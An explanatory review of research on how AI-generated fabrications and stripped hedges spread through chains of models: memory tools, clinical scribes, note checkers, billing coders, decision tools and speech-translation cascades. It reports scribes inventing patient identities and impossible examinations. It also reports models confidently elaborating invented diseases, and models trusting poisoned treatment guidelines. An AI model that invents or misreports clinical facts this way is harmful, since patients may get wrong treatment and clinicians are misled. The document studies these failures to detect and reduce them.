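Rewriting can remove hedges such as "someone mentioned that" in "Someone mentioned that Alice was promoted", which are a sign that the claim may be unreliable. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Kwon tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored "facts" for a language model to use later. Both rewrote all ten hedged remarks about a user's access rights as plain statements, such as "Alice's clearance is admin". A system that stored the remarks word for word kept the hedges.

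The change in wording affected what later models did. Kwon had five models decide on requests for access to restricted material that Alice was only entitled to view. When told plainly that Alice was an admin, each model wrongly approved 81% of the requests. When told she was "probably" an admin, two models approved none and the others approved 24% to 40%. Attributing the claim to an official "system of record" had the same effect as stating it plainly. The models responded to how confident the sentence sounded, so a rewriting that removed the hedge also removed their main reason for caution.

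Rewriting can also make claims less confident. In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions' confidence scores initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but after 100 handoffs all of them had converged to about 4.4. If well-supported and doubtful claims end up in the same moderate tone, the tone no longer helps readers tell them apart, which also makes fabrications harder to detect.

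Even when the doubt survives, the false detail can spread. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had four models write articles over several rounds from conflicting accounts, most of them false. In some chains, the models also read the previous round's articles, and in others they read more of the original accounts instead. By the last round, 92 of 96 articles in the first group contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 in the second. This difference is small, and one model, Kimi-K2.6, accounted for six of the seven articles. Only 14 articles in the first group endorsed the claim, compared with 22 in the second. For example, one false claim put a NASA briefing in Houston instead of Washington, and a typical article reported that "most community posts" placed it there. A check that looks only for endorsement would miss most of the articles that contain the false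 claim.

A model may also fail to pass on doubts it can recognize. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave GPT-4o sets of web pages that repeated an invented claim, such as the year a fictional town was founded. All the pages in a set ultimately relied on one weak source, for instance an anonymous forum guess. When asked directly about the sourcing, GPT-4o identified it as weak or circular in 97 of 100 cases. It then summarized each set and answered a question from the summary alone, and 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established.

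GPT-4o presented 76 of the 100 claims as established when it answered from the summary, and 72 when it had all the pages. The summary added little to an existing problem, which is that GPT-4o rarely used its judgment of the sources unless asked for it. Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that the judgment "is lost in the handoff, not in the model" therefore seems only half right. When they attached that judgment to the summary as an explicit label, the number of claims presented as established fell to 3.

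## Clinical records: noticing a fabrication versus repeating it

GPT-4o identified weak sourcing when Jiao and colleagues asked about it, but usually presented weakly sourced claims as established when given a different task. This matters in medicine because most models that process patient records are used for tasks other than checking them, such as summarizing, assigning codes or recommending treatment, and a growing share of the text they process was written by another model.

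### What AI scribes put in the record

Fox and colleagues put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in 2026 to find out what the products get wrong. Fifty-seven were British general practice consultations with actors as patients, 45 were American outpatient visits from a public dataset, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565.

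Claude Opus 5 searched every note for errors in 12 separate passes, and 5,898 of its suggestions seemed important enough to review. Claude and GPT-5.5 then compared each suggestion with the transcript, under instructions to reject it if they reasonably could, and a third model decided the cases where they disagreed. The 618 accepted suggestions came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes. They represent perhaps 265 distinct errors, because several passes often found the same one.

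The 31.3% covers errors of every kind, including omissions. Invented identities were the second-largest group and appeared in notes from 34 consultations. When the recording did not make a patient's name or sex clear, the scribes tended to supply one, and one note referred to a man who had introduced himself as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". Two of the three products also recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place because the consultations were by telephone. In one call, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't, yet the note has an examination section that describes the rash. The researchers found this fault in ten consultations but don't know how many of the others were by telephone, so they give no rate.

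Some of these errors would be less common in practice. The scribes had no access to a patient record, whereas a hospital's system would often fill in the name, sex and date automatically. Excluding invented identities and dates from the count lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8%.

A later model with only the note could notice some of the errors. One note gives the patient's temperature as 13.7°C, which no conscious patient could have. Another dates the onset of a problem to December 2025, which conflicts with the patient's stated age. But in a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Some people are allergic to aspirin, and the rest of the note may not contradict the entry. Doctors give aspirin early in a suspected heart attack, so a decision tool that correctly applied the recorded allergy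 would advise against a drug the patient may urgently need.

Fabrications are also rare when counted by sentence. Fox and colleagues cite *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), a study from a scribe company. In it, 50 doctors examined 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models and found hallucinations in 1.47%. At that rate, about 15% of flags from the detector in the earlier example (60% recall, 5% false-alarm rate) would be correct.

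### The instruction sets how much a checker flags

A hospital could add a model solely to check each note, but how much it flags depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. Fox and colleagues compared two instructions for Claude Opus 5. The strict one told it to reject a suspected error if it could defend doing so, and the lenient one told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The model upheld 9.3% of suspected errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. It found at least one error in 27.8% of the 115 notes involved under the strict instruction and in 96.5% under the lenient one. The choice of model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 found errors in 54.8% of the notes under the strict instruction.

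The instruction seems mainly to change the threshold for accepting an error. The lenient review upheld all 134 errors that the full strict panel had upheld, plus 889 more, so Claude kept the clearest cases and also accepted weaker ones. The instruction also changed what counted as an error. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, and the lenient review upheld 88.5%.

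Changing a detector's threshold trades missed errors for false alarms but doesn't make it better at distinguishing faulty notes from sound ones. A report that a checking model found errors in 28% or 97% of notes is therefore weak evidence of its ability. Measuring that ability requires testing the model on both notes known to be sound and notes known to be faulty, with the exact instruction it will have in use.

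The audit can't establish which instruction is closer to the truth. Two clinicians reviewed 13 suspected errors that the strict panel had rejected and judged every one genuine, which suggests the strict standard misses many real errors. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in total, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever the researchers showed them. Clinicians often disagree about such cases. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement scored 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

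Both models in the audit had the transcript, which made fabrications one of the easier kinds of error to confirm. The panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. The transcript shows whether a fact was invented, whereas the importance of a missing fact is a matter of opinion. A downstream model that has only the note can't check it against the transcript, so fabrications probably become among the hardest errors to confirm.

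### How errors in the transcript reach the record

Jiang and colleagues, whose experiment produced the metformin sentence, changed the audio and measured the effect on a later model, whereas Fox and colleagues counted errors in finished notes. Jiang's team used Whisper large-v3 to transcribe 272 simulated consultations, first from the clean recordings and then with added noise. A language model, Qwen3-235B, turned each transcript into a structured record with a triage level, using the same settings every time. GPT-5.2 scored the records from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had checked. A score of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe, meaning the record contained at least one error that could plausibly put the patient at greater risk.

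The researchers used two kinds of noise: steady sounds from places such as offices and traffic, and recordings of other people talking. At 15 decibels, the patient's and doctor's speech was about 32 times as powerful as the noise, and at 5 decibels it was about three times as powerful.

| Audio | Word error rate | Extra words | Unsafe records | Unsafe records with evidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
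| Clean | 16.5% | 3.0% | 13.6% | not reported |
| Steady noise, 15 dB | 17.3% | 2.5% | 27.2% | not reported |
| Steady noise, 10 dB | 18.0% | 2.3% | 25.7% | not reported |
| Steady noise, 5 dB | 20.6% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 33.5% |
| Background speech, 5 dB | 54.7% | 14.6% | 91.5% | 71.0% |

Mild steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but doubled the number of unsafe records, from 37 to 74. Hospitals that judge a speech recognizer by its word error rate would have seen almost no difference.

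Most of this increase probably came from words Whisper lost or misheard rather than from fabrications, since it wrote fewer extra words with steady noise than without it. Jiang and colleagues point to reversed negations, such as "I see a rash" for "I don't see a rash". That explanation fits the results at 5 decibels, where the share of consultations with such an error rose from 19.1% to 39.7%. At 15 decibels the share rose only to 20.2%, or three more consultations, too few to account for 37 more unsafe records.

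Background speech is more relevant to fabrication, because it made Whisper write nearly five times as many extra words at 5 decibels. Even at 15 decibels, two-thirds of the records were unsafe. But these transcripts had so many other errors that the experiment can't isolate the effect of the invented words.

The errors affected the triage level less than the rest of the record. With background speech at 5 decibels, 92% of the records contained at least one false warning sign or other false safety-critical item that was absent from the record made from clean audio, but the triage level changed in less than a fifth of the consultations. The triage scale has only three levels, so many false items would leave a patient at the same level, especially one who was already at the top. This is a simpler explanation than Qwen recognizing the false items and ignoring them.

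### Why a filter that trusts the transcript still helps

Jiang and colleagues' evidence filter, which discards inexact quotations, is the last step of a longer check. Qwen first drafts the record, supporting each safety-related entry with a quotation from the transcript. It then reviews its own draft, but can only remove material. Finally, the filter leaves the most important fields blank if no matching quotation remains. At 5 decibels, the full check reduced unsafe records from 249 to 193 with background speech and from 110 to 91 with steady noise.

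Since the filter can't remove what the recognizer invented, the improvement must come mainly from removing entries that Qwen itself added. A garbled transcript leaves many gaps for a note writer to fill with guesses, which the filter then deletes. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to noise, because 37 records were unsafe even with clean audio, and the researchers don't report how the filter performs there.

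Blank fields can also mislead clinicians, who may read an empty allergy field as "no allergies" although it could equally mean that the program found no usable quotation. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter sacrifices completeness for traceability.

### Diagnoses planted in hospital records

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) followed a single false item, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' experiment many errors reached the later model at once. The study used records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public collection of American intensive care data that predates language models. Qwen3.8-27B first rewrote one passage of a record without changing its meaning. It then added a diagnosis to the passage that appeared nowhere else in the record, using cautious wording such as "cannot be excluded". The added diagnosis was one that often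 accompanies the patient's main illness in one set of records, and one that rarely does in another.

A second model, the reader, wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary from each version of the record. The researchers counted a diagnosis as propagated if the reader mentioned it when given the altered record but not when given the otherwise identical control. Their main reader, Gemma-4-26B, propagated 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones. Across five other readers, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones.

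The readers nearly always listed the diagnosis as possible, and none presented it as confirmed in more than 0.6% of its summaries. The two memory products in Kwon's experiment did much worse, turning every hedged remark into a plain fact, but the readers had explicit instructions to preserve any uncertainty expressed in the notes. A summarizer without that instruction might do worse.

Ordinary quality measures did not reveal the planted diagnoses. Liu and colleagues compared summaries of altered and control records by their similarity to the clinician's own summary and by a model judge's ratings. Only 2 of 70 comparisons showed a statistically detectable change, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. A single extra "possible" diagnosis is a small part of a long summary, so a hospital that monitored only average scores would probably miss it.

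A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries agreed with the automatic count in 22 of them. But the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses unsupported and found most of the other ten reasonable given the record. In those ten cases, repeating the diagnosis may have been harmless or even sensible. Of the 14 unsupported diagnoses, seven propagated, and the clinician thought five of these would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

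### Why leaving something out is not the same as noticing it

Gemma left out about three-quarters of the related diagnoses and five-sixths of the unrelated ones. Several of Liu and colleagues' results make it unlikely that Gemma omitted them mainly because it recognized them as false.

Medical plausibility made little difference. A model checking whether diagnoses fit the patient should have dropped the unrelated ones much more often than the related ones, but the difference between 24.6% and 16.1% was not statistically significant. Length seemed to matter at least as much, and longer passages are more likely to survive any summary, whether or not they are true. When a second model, Nemotron, wrote the planted text, additions of one to six words propagated 6.6% of the time. Additions of seven to twelve words propagated about twice as often, whichever model wrote them.

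The comparison between readers is also evidence against detection. The two readers that scored highest for accuracy when summarizing the unaltered records repeated the most planted diagnoses, and the lowest-scoring reader repeated the fewest. The lowest-scoring reader is unlikely to have been the best at spotting false diagnoses. It probably left out more of everything, including things a good summary should contain.

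Testing whether a summarizer can tell planted diagnoses from real ones would require comparing how often it drops each. If it leaves out 80% of the planted possibilities and 80% of the genuine ones that doctors recorded, it has not distinguished between them. The difference between the two rates would correspond to recall minus the false-alarm rate. Every record in the experiment contained at least three genuine hedged findings, so the records could support this test, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many of these findings the readers dropped.

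Repeating a diagnosis also doesn't show that the reader failed to doubt it. The instructions called for only the summary, with no commentary, so a reader could signal doubt about a diagnosis only by leaving it out. If asked, the model might have questioned some of the diagnoses it repeated.

Text from an AI can also affect later summaries without containing a planted error. In another part of the study, Qwen wrote summaries of the earlier notes, and the researchers inserted them into the record at intervals. When these summaries made up a quarter of the record, the share of claims in Gemma's output supported by the clinician's own summary was 3.7 percentage points lower than with records padded to the same length with copied human notes. Having Qwen reword the copied notes made almost no difference, so the cause must be which information Qwen's summaries included, rather than the style of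 AI writing.

### Made-up diseases and false advice

A planted diagnosis is usually a claim about one patient that no model could check without access to that patient. Omar and colleagues tested claims that a model could in principle reject from general knowledge. They wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* (2025) describes the study, which appeared in *Communications Medicine*. The models often explained the invented term in confident detail. According to Medical Economics (2025), the six models did so in 50% to 82.7% of cases, with GPT-4o at 53%.

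In a chain of models, this behavior would add to a fabrication as well as repeat it. If a model writing a clinical note invented the name of a syndrome, a decision tool that explained the syndrome would add causes and treatments. The record would then contain several statements that agree with one another but are all based on the same invention.

Omar and colleagues also added one line to the prompt, reminding the model that some of the information might be inaccurate. Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, says this reduced the errors "nearly in half", and Medical Economics reports a 23% error rate for GPT-4o with the warning. The warning can't have given GPT-4o any new medical knowledge, so the model already had at least some unused ability to treat the invented terms as doubtful.

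It is less clear that the warning made GPT-4o better at telling real terms from invented ones. Like the lenient instruction in the scribe audit, it may have just shifted the threshold for flagging a term. A model warned that its input may be wrong could also flag rare diseases, new drugs and unusual test results that are real. The gain is worth having only if the model still accepts most of these, so a fair test would have to include them.

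*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classifies this experiment as unlike real use because the false details were deliberate. That objection is weaker for a chain of models, since a speech recognizer can write "oxyconosol" by mistake. But such mistakes tend to resemble a real word that somebody said, and a model may respond differently to them than to a syndrome the researchers made up.

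The second study, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, comes closer to testing what happens when false text is already in the record. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026), the researchers took real hospital discharge summaries and added one false recommendation to each. One of these recommendations advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models accepted it. The researchers also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians. Mount Sinai reports that the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, while *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

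Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false claims more often in discharge notes than in social media posts. Klang concludes that the way a claim is written affects these models' responses more than whether it is correct. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the notes and posts contained different claims. A myth that circulates on Reddit may have been debunked many times in a model's training data, whereas new bad advice in a discharge note has not. Still, the result is discouraging for clinical chains, because an AI scribe's notes have the same professional style as a doctor's.

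*Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, reports that larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with some exceptions. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the more accurate readers repeated more of the planted diagnoses. The two studies differ in many ways, but this contrast would make sense if greater knowledge helps a model reject bad general advice but doesn't help it tell whether a doctor really suspected a particular illness.

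### Checking a record and using it

Models often do better when asked to look for a problem than when they encounter it without being asked to look for it. The cleanest evidence is still Jiao and colleagues' experiment because GPT-4o saw the same web pages in both conditions, although the experiment comes from outside medicine.

*When Helpfulness Backfires* found a similar failure to use knowledge, in this case about drug names. The researchers asked models to write content that treated a drug's brand name and generic name as two different drugs. The models often complied even when they knew enough to recognize the request as flawed. Here the false premise came from the user, though, and a model may defer more to a user than to a note it is summarizing.

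The best evidence on how models check clinical notes and how they handle them in ordinary use comes from notes with different kinds of errors. Ma and colleagues' system did fairly well on MEDEC, where the errors conflicted with the rest of the case. Liu and colleagues planted diagnoses that nothing else in the record contradicted. The models might have missed those diagnoses even if asked to check, just as GPT-4o did little better than guessing on MEDFABRIC's altered research findings. A proper comparison would give one model the same altered and unaltered notes twice, once to summarize and once to check.

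Such a comparison would also show how much a hospital could gain from an extra checking step that uses no new information. The gain could be large for the patient with the impossible temperature, because the evidence is in the note and a summarizer may not be checking for it. There would be almost no gain for the patient with the invented aspirin allergy. A checker could only flag every allergy as unconfirmed, including the real ones, unless the hospital had kept the audio or an earlier record to compare with the note.

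### Billing codes and decisions

Billing models come late in the chain and usually receive only the note. An error at this stage can last, because a diagnosis code stays in the patient's record and other software reads it. A brief literature search found no experiment that measured how many known fabrications billing models flagged in notes, but it may have missed one.

The usual tests of automatic coding can't show whether a model notices a fabrication in a clinical note. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, for example, Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave small language models fictional notes and compared their diagnostic codes with the right codes for those notes. This is a sensible way to find a coder's own mistakes. But if a scribe had invented the diagnosis in the note, a model that coded it faithfully would get full marks, and one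 that declined to code it would lose them. Developers who train or select coders by such scores are, if anything, favoring models that code notes as written.

Some coding systems include a different kind of check. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) filters out any code that doesn't exist, but codes that exist and are wrong for the patient persist at a rate of 12%. The filter can compare a code with the official list, just as a model can reject "oxyconosol" as a drug name, but the list doesn't include which diseases the patient has.

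A coder can also invent a diagnosis from a sound note. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes a model that confused an ordinary hemoglobin result with hemoglobin A1c, a test for diabetes, and assigned a diabetes code. The researchers don't know how common such mistakes are. This one resembles the step from "takes metformin" to "diabetic" in the hypothetical chain after the ankle transcript, but that coder would have started from a fabrication. Anyone who later found an unexplained diabetes code would have trouble telling whether the coder had misread a sound note or relied on a fabrication.

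There is slightly more evidence on decision tools, though again no direct test with false notes turned up. The triage results from Jiang and colleagues come from a model that read the faulty transcript directly, and they do not isolate fabrications. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* tested a related weakness by giving models an authentic treatment guideline and an altered copy. In 10,500 trials, the models chose the altered copy 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

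Detection depended heavily on what the researchers had changed in the guideline. The models chose the altered copy over the authentic one 61.7% of the time when a drug warning was missing and 54.2% of the time when a dose was incorrect, both worse than chance. Models designed to reason at length before answering picked the authentic guideline in 71.2% of trials on average, compared with 57.4% for the others. All the models could compare the false version with a correct one, which a decision tool reading a single false note would not be able to do.

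Decision tools also introduce errors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 responses from a tool in Kenyan primary care and found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of them. In one, the tool read "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In another, it stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinician had recorded nothing about dehydration.

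## Translation chains: judging a translation without the original

When a patient and a doctor speak different languages, the chain may include a translation model. In a speech-translation cascade, a speech recognizer transcribes the speaker's words in their original language, and a second model translates the transcript. Text can also be translated through an intermediate, or pivot, language. For instance, one model translates the original into English, and another translates the English into the final language.

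Suppose the ankle patient's doctor reads Spanish. The transcript says "My ankle hurts. I take Metformin," and the translation model writes "Me duele el tobillo. Tomo metformina." The Spanish is fluent and matches the transcript, but the patient mentioned only the ankle. The same error can pass through a pivot language. If a letter in Irish mentions only the ankle and the English version adds the metformin, an accurate Chinese translation of the English will include the drug too. A reviewer who compared the Chinese with the English would approve it.

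Translation may also remove the contrast between a smooth invented sentence and the false starts of real speech, which can be a clue to fabrication. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) tested systems on translating 80 hesitant telephone utterances into eight languages. When a system failed to preserve a hesitation or self-correction, it usually left it out. The study did not examine fabrications, but these omissions should make an invented sentence harder to distinguish from the real speech around it.

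### What counts as a hallucination in translation

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, define hallucinations as translations with content that is detached from the source text, and distinguish two kinds. A *detached* hallucination is mostly fluent but has little or nothing to do with the source. An *oscillatory* one repeats words or phrases that the source does not repeat, much like a speech recognizer's loops. In a detached example from *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022), a sentence about a marvelous view from a window becomes "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

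Language models that translate on request also fail in other ways, so *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes refusals and output in the wrong language. A reader can often notice these failures without seeing the source text.

"Tomo metformina" is a faithful translation by all these definitions, because the drug is in the transcript. Research on translation hallucinations is mostly about fabrications introduced in the last step of the chain.

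In 2023, hallucinations were common only for some languages. Guerreiro and colleagues tested M2M-100, a family of translation models, between English and 32 other languages. For languages with little training data, the average hallucination rate was between 11% and 15%, depending on model size. The median was below 3%, so a few languages accounted for most of the hallucinations. For languages with plenty of data, the average was at most 0.025%. These models are old, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

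Some of the hallucinations were stock phrases. More than one in eight of those in Tamil contained toxic language, and the same toxic sentences appeared as translations of different source texts. The researchers found exact copies of these sentences in the web data used to build the models' training set. A downstream program could look for such sentences without the original, just as it could look for "thanks for watching" in a transcript.

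### Detectors that compare a translation with its source

Dale and colleagues compared several detectors on 3,415 German-to-English translations that professional annotators had labeled. Of these, 323 were hallucinations. The detectors most easily found "fully detached" hallucinations, in which nothing comes from the source.

| Detector | What it needs | AUC, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached |
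|---|---|---|---|
| Character overlap (chrF) | A human translation | 75.4% | 89.6% |
| Word probability | The translation model and the original | 83.0% | 93.5% |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | The translation model and the original | 84.9% | 98.7% |
| Quality estimation (COMET-QE) | The original | 70.2% | 66.1% |
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | The original | 91.7% | 98.5% |
| Mutual entailment (XNLI) | The original | 90.9% | 98.7% |

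Two of the detectors use data from inside the translation model. One averages the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. The other, ALTI+, estimates how much the source sentence contributed to each word, rather than the words already written. LaBSE turns the source and the translation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar the lists are. The entailment detector estimates whether the source and the translation imply each other.

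These methods all need the original, and even with it they raise many false alarms. When LaBSE was set to catch 90% of all hallucinations, only 25.9% of its flags were correct, even though hallucinations were unusually common in this test. The annotators had labeled only suspicious cases from a pool of 1.8 million translations.

In a chain, these detectors use the transcript or the pivot text as the "original". "I take Metformin" and "Tomo metformina" mean the same thing, so LaBSE would score them as very similar. ALTI+ should also detect no problem, because the Spanish words do come from the English ones. An invented sentence would therefore score better on these detectors the more accurately it was translated.

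Comparing a translation with a faulty source can hide an error that is obvious from the translation alone. Guerreiro and colleagues detected oscillatory hallucinations by counting how often the most repeated four-word phrase appeared in the translation and in the source, and flagging the translation if its count was higher by at least two. If a recognizer writes the same phrase 20 times and the translator translates all 20, the counts match and the rule doesn't flag the translation. Counting repetitions only in the translation would detect the error.

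Getting a second model's translation has a similar weakness. When one M2M model produced a detached hallucination, others in the family often did too, probably because they were trained on the same data. Unrelated models were more helpful. But even an unrelated model would translate "I take Metformin" as "Tomo metformina" if an earlier model had fabricated the English sentence.

### Scoring quality without a human translation

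Quality estimation uses the original text and its translation to predict how good the translation is, without a human translation for comparison. It does not exactly measure whether content is invented, which may be why COMET-QE barely separated hallucinations from less severe errors in Dale and colleagues' test.

Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020), in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, trained models based on BERT, an early language model, to predict how much of a translation a professional would have to edit. They compared a full model, which read both the source and the translation, with models that read only one of them. With only the translation, the models kept at least 90% of the full model's correlation with the true scores on five of eight test sets, and 77% on the worst. Models that read only the source also did fairly well, though they had no information about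 the translation, so the translation-only results are weaker evidence for text-only detection than they first appear.

Sun and colleagues argue that the models were judging how fluent the translation was and how complicated the source was. The data made this easy because many sentences in the English-to-German sets came from software manuals and followed patterns like "Click X to go to Y". About 37% of the translations contained a double quotation mark, and nearly three-quarters of those needed little or no editing, so a model could do well by giving good scores to translations with quotation marks.

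Sun and colleagues then paired translations with randomly chosen source sentences and gave these pairs the worst possible score. The correlation of the models that read both texts fell to about zero, so they had evidently not learned to check whether the two texts meant the same thing. In the earlier comparison, the models that read only the translation kept up because the models that read both texts made little use of the source.

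Most of the translations were also good. In one English-to-German test set, 15.8% needed heavy editing, and the full model identified only 14.5% of those. A fluent, invented sentence would be even harder for such a model to catch. Sun and colleagues' result therefore shows that a model can detect some quality problems, such as clumsy grammar, from the translation alone, but it doesn't show that a model can detect invented content this way.

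Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *HydraQE*, note that quality scores are still unreliable for fluent but unrelated translations, so they trained their system on mismatched pairs with a score of zero. HydraQE also takes the original speech as input instead of a transcript. In a 2026 competition, its scores agreed with human ratings of individual sentences slightly better than those of CometKiwi, a text system that had the correct transcripts. But the rank correlations were only about 0.29 and 0.285, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so neither system is close to reliably detecting a single invented sentence.

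Without the correct transcript, a text-based scorer has to rely on one produced by a speech recognizer. In *SpeechQE*, Han, Duh and Carpuat (2024) found that replacing correct transcripts with automatic ones lowered a scorer's correlation with its target from 0.967 to 0.910 for English-to-German speech translation. The loss is small on average, but an average can hide failures on rare fabrications. If the scorer uses the same faulty transcript as the translator, the translation will appear to match the source. Even a separate recognizer may not solve this. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) reports that scores are too high when the recognizer is related to the system under test.

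### Translating back

People who cannot read a translation often have a model translate it back into their own language and compare the result with the original. According to the research review in *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026), this back-translation helped physicians catch a critical error in a medication instruction more often than quality estimation did. In another study, it made users more confident without improving their translations.

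The oldest objection to round-trip translation is that errors can cancel out. A bad translation of "tit for tat" can come back as "tit for tat" if the second model reverses the first one's mistake. Round trips are still useful for comparing models, and *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) uses them as a benchmark. *M-GATE* (2026), another such benchmark, acknowledges that it cannot rule out errors that cancel, but cites evidence that round-trip scores tend to agree with human ratings. Oksanen's review adds that this agreement is good for whole systems but weak for single sentences, which are what a downstream reader has to judge.

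Errors in the last translation step often survive back-translation. *AskQE* (2025) planted critical errors in translations and had GPT-4 judge whether each was still recognizable after back-translation. Between 87% and 90% were, depending on the kind of error.

Oksanen found that training a back-translator on the relevant subject can make it worse at revealing errors. The experiment used farm machinery manuals in 24 languages, with 5,332 planted errors such as a service interval of 300 hours instead of 30. The back-translator was EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European language model. Excluding deleted conditions, its English translations revealed 87% of the errors before it was trained on other manuals from the same manufacturer, and 67% afterwards. For errors that weakened "must" to "should", the share fell from 94% to 30%. Meanwhile, its score on a standard measure of translation quality rose from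 80.0 to 84.9.

The manuals reuse so much text that 69% and 42% of the passages in the two test manuals also appeared word for word in the training manuals. The trained model had apparently learned the usual English sentence and wrote it even when the foreign text meant something else. A back-translator trained on medical notes could likewise replace a patient's unusual dose with the usual one. All these detection rates are probably somewhat too high, because the program that counted visible errors was given the change to look for.

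Oksanen also trained the same small model to read the English and the translation together and report differences. It caught 22% of the errors before training and 90% after, and flagged 3.4% of unmodified passages. In a small check of its alerts on real Finnish text, most were false. AskQE had found the opposite ranking, with back-translation working better than a system that answered questions directly from the original and the translation. The results are compatible because Oksanen's checker also did much worse than back-translation before training. Which method works better seems to depend on whether the checker is trained for the task.

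Both methods need the original for comparison, so neither can detect a fabrication from the translated text alone. In a chain, the choice of original also matters. Translating "Tomo metformina" back into English gives "I take metformin", which matches the transcript, but that match can't show whether the transcript itself is correct. Reading the back-translation aloud to the patient would be a real check, but it would rely on the patient's knowledge.

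Round-trip checks may be especially likely to miss generic fabrications. *IndicDBBench* (2026) found that round-trip scores depended mainly on how predictable the text was rather than on translation quality. English text that had leaked from the prompt into a translation came back unchanged and scored perfectly. A stock phrase such as "thanks for watching" should also score higher than a patient's rambling description of pain.

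Even for last-step errors, back-translation is not always better than simpler methods. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested it on 3,000 translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Reviewing the 20% of translations that lost the most in the round trip would catch 139 (67.1%) of the major errors. Using a simpler score, based partly on how unfamiliar the source passage was, would catch 147, including 128 of the same errors.

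### Inventions in speech-translation cascades

The best recent evidence that translators pass on a recognizer's inventions comes from *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), which compared 22 speech-translation systems, 12 of them cascades. In one test, Papi and colleagues added background noise from the same collection Jiang and colleagues used in the ankle experiment. Inspecting outputs by hand, they found that recognizers often hallucinated in noise and that the language models translating the transcripts "propagate or amplify these errors". They do not report how often this happened or whether a translator ever dropped an invention, so the finding gives no propagation rate.

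Other studies of cascades mix fabrications with recognition errors. In *VākQA* (2026), a speech recognizer replaced the Telugu word for ringworm with a similar-sounding word, and a language model asked about the cause answered "heat" instead of "fungus". Using automatic transcripts made 11.9% of answers worse and 4.8% better. Translation reduced answer quality more than recognition did. Translating a perfect transcript before answering lowered the average score from 3.63 to 2.74, and full cascades scored between 2.44 and 2.80.

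### Whether direct speech translation avoids the problem

A direct system translates speech without first writing a transcript. The newest kind, often called a speech language model, joins an audio encoder to a large language model. It has the audio while it writes the translation, so it could in principle avoid an invented sentence that a text-only translator would have to accept from a transcript.

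Papi and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Every system lost at least 38% of its quality score when the background noise was a babble of voices, but five of the six speech language models held up at least as well as the cascades. In most other conditions, cascades were the most reliable. But the scores measure overall quality, so a system could hold up better by losing fewer real words, without inventing fewer.

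Other experiments have produced conflicting results on noisy speech. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, found that an audio model answered questions in noisy Korean speech better than a cascade with a similar language model. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, also matched the language models but found the reverse. Speech models had an advantage on clean audio but a disadvantage of up to 7.6% when the noise was as loud as the speech. Neither result is specifically about translation or fabrications. The choice of recognizer and language may explain the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this.

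Billa also examined the speech models' internal states and found the literal transcript forming there. Removing this text information impaired the models, so they were using it. If a direct translator works this way, it can still invent a sentence while recognizing the speech and then translate the invention correctly, and it would leave no written transcript to check.

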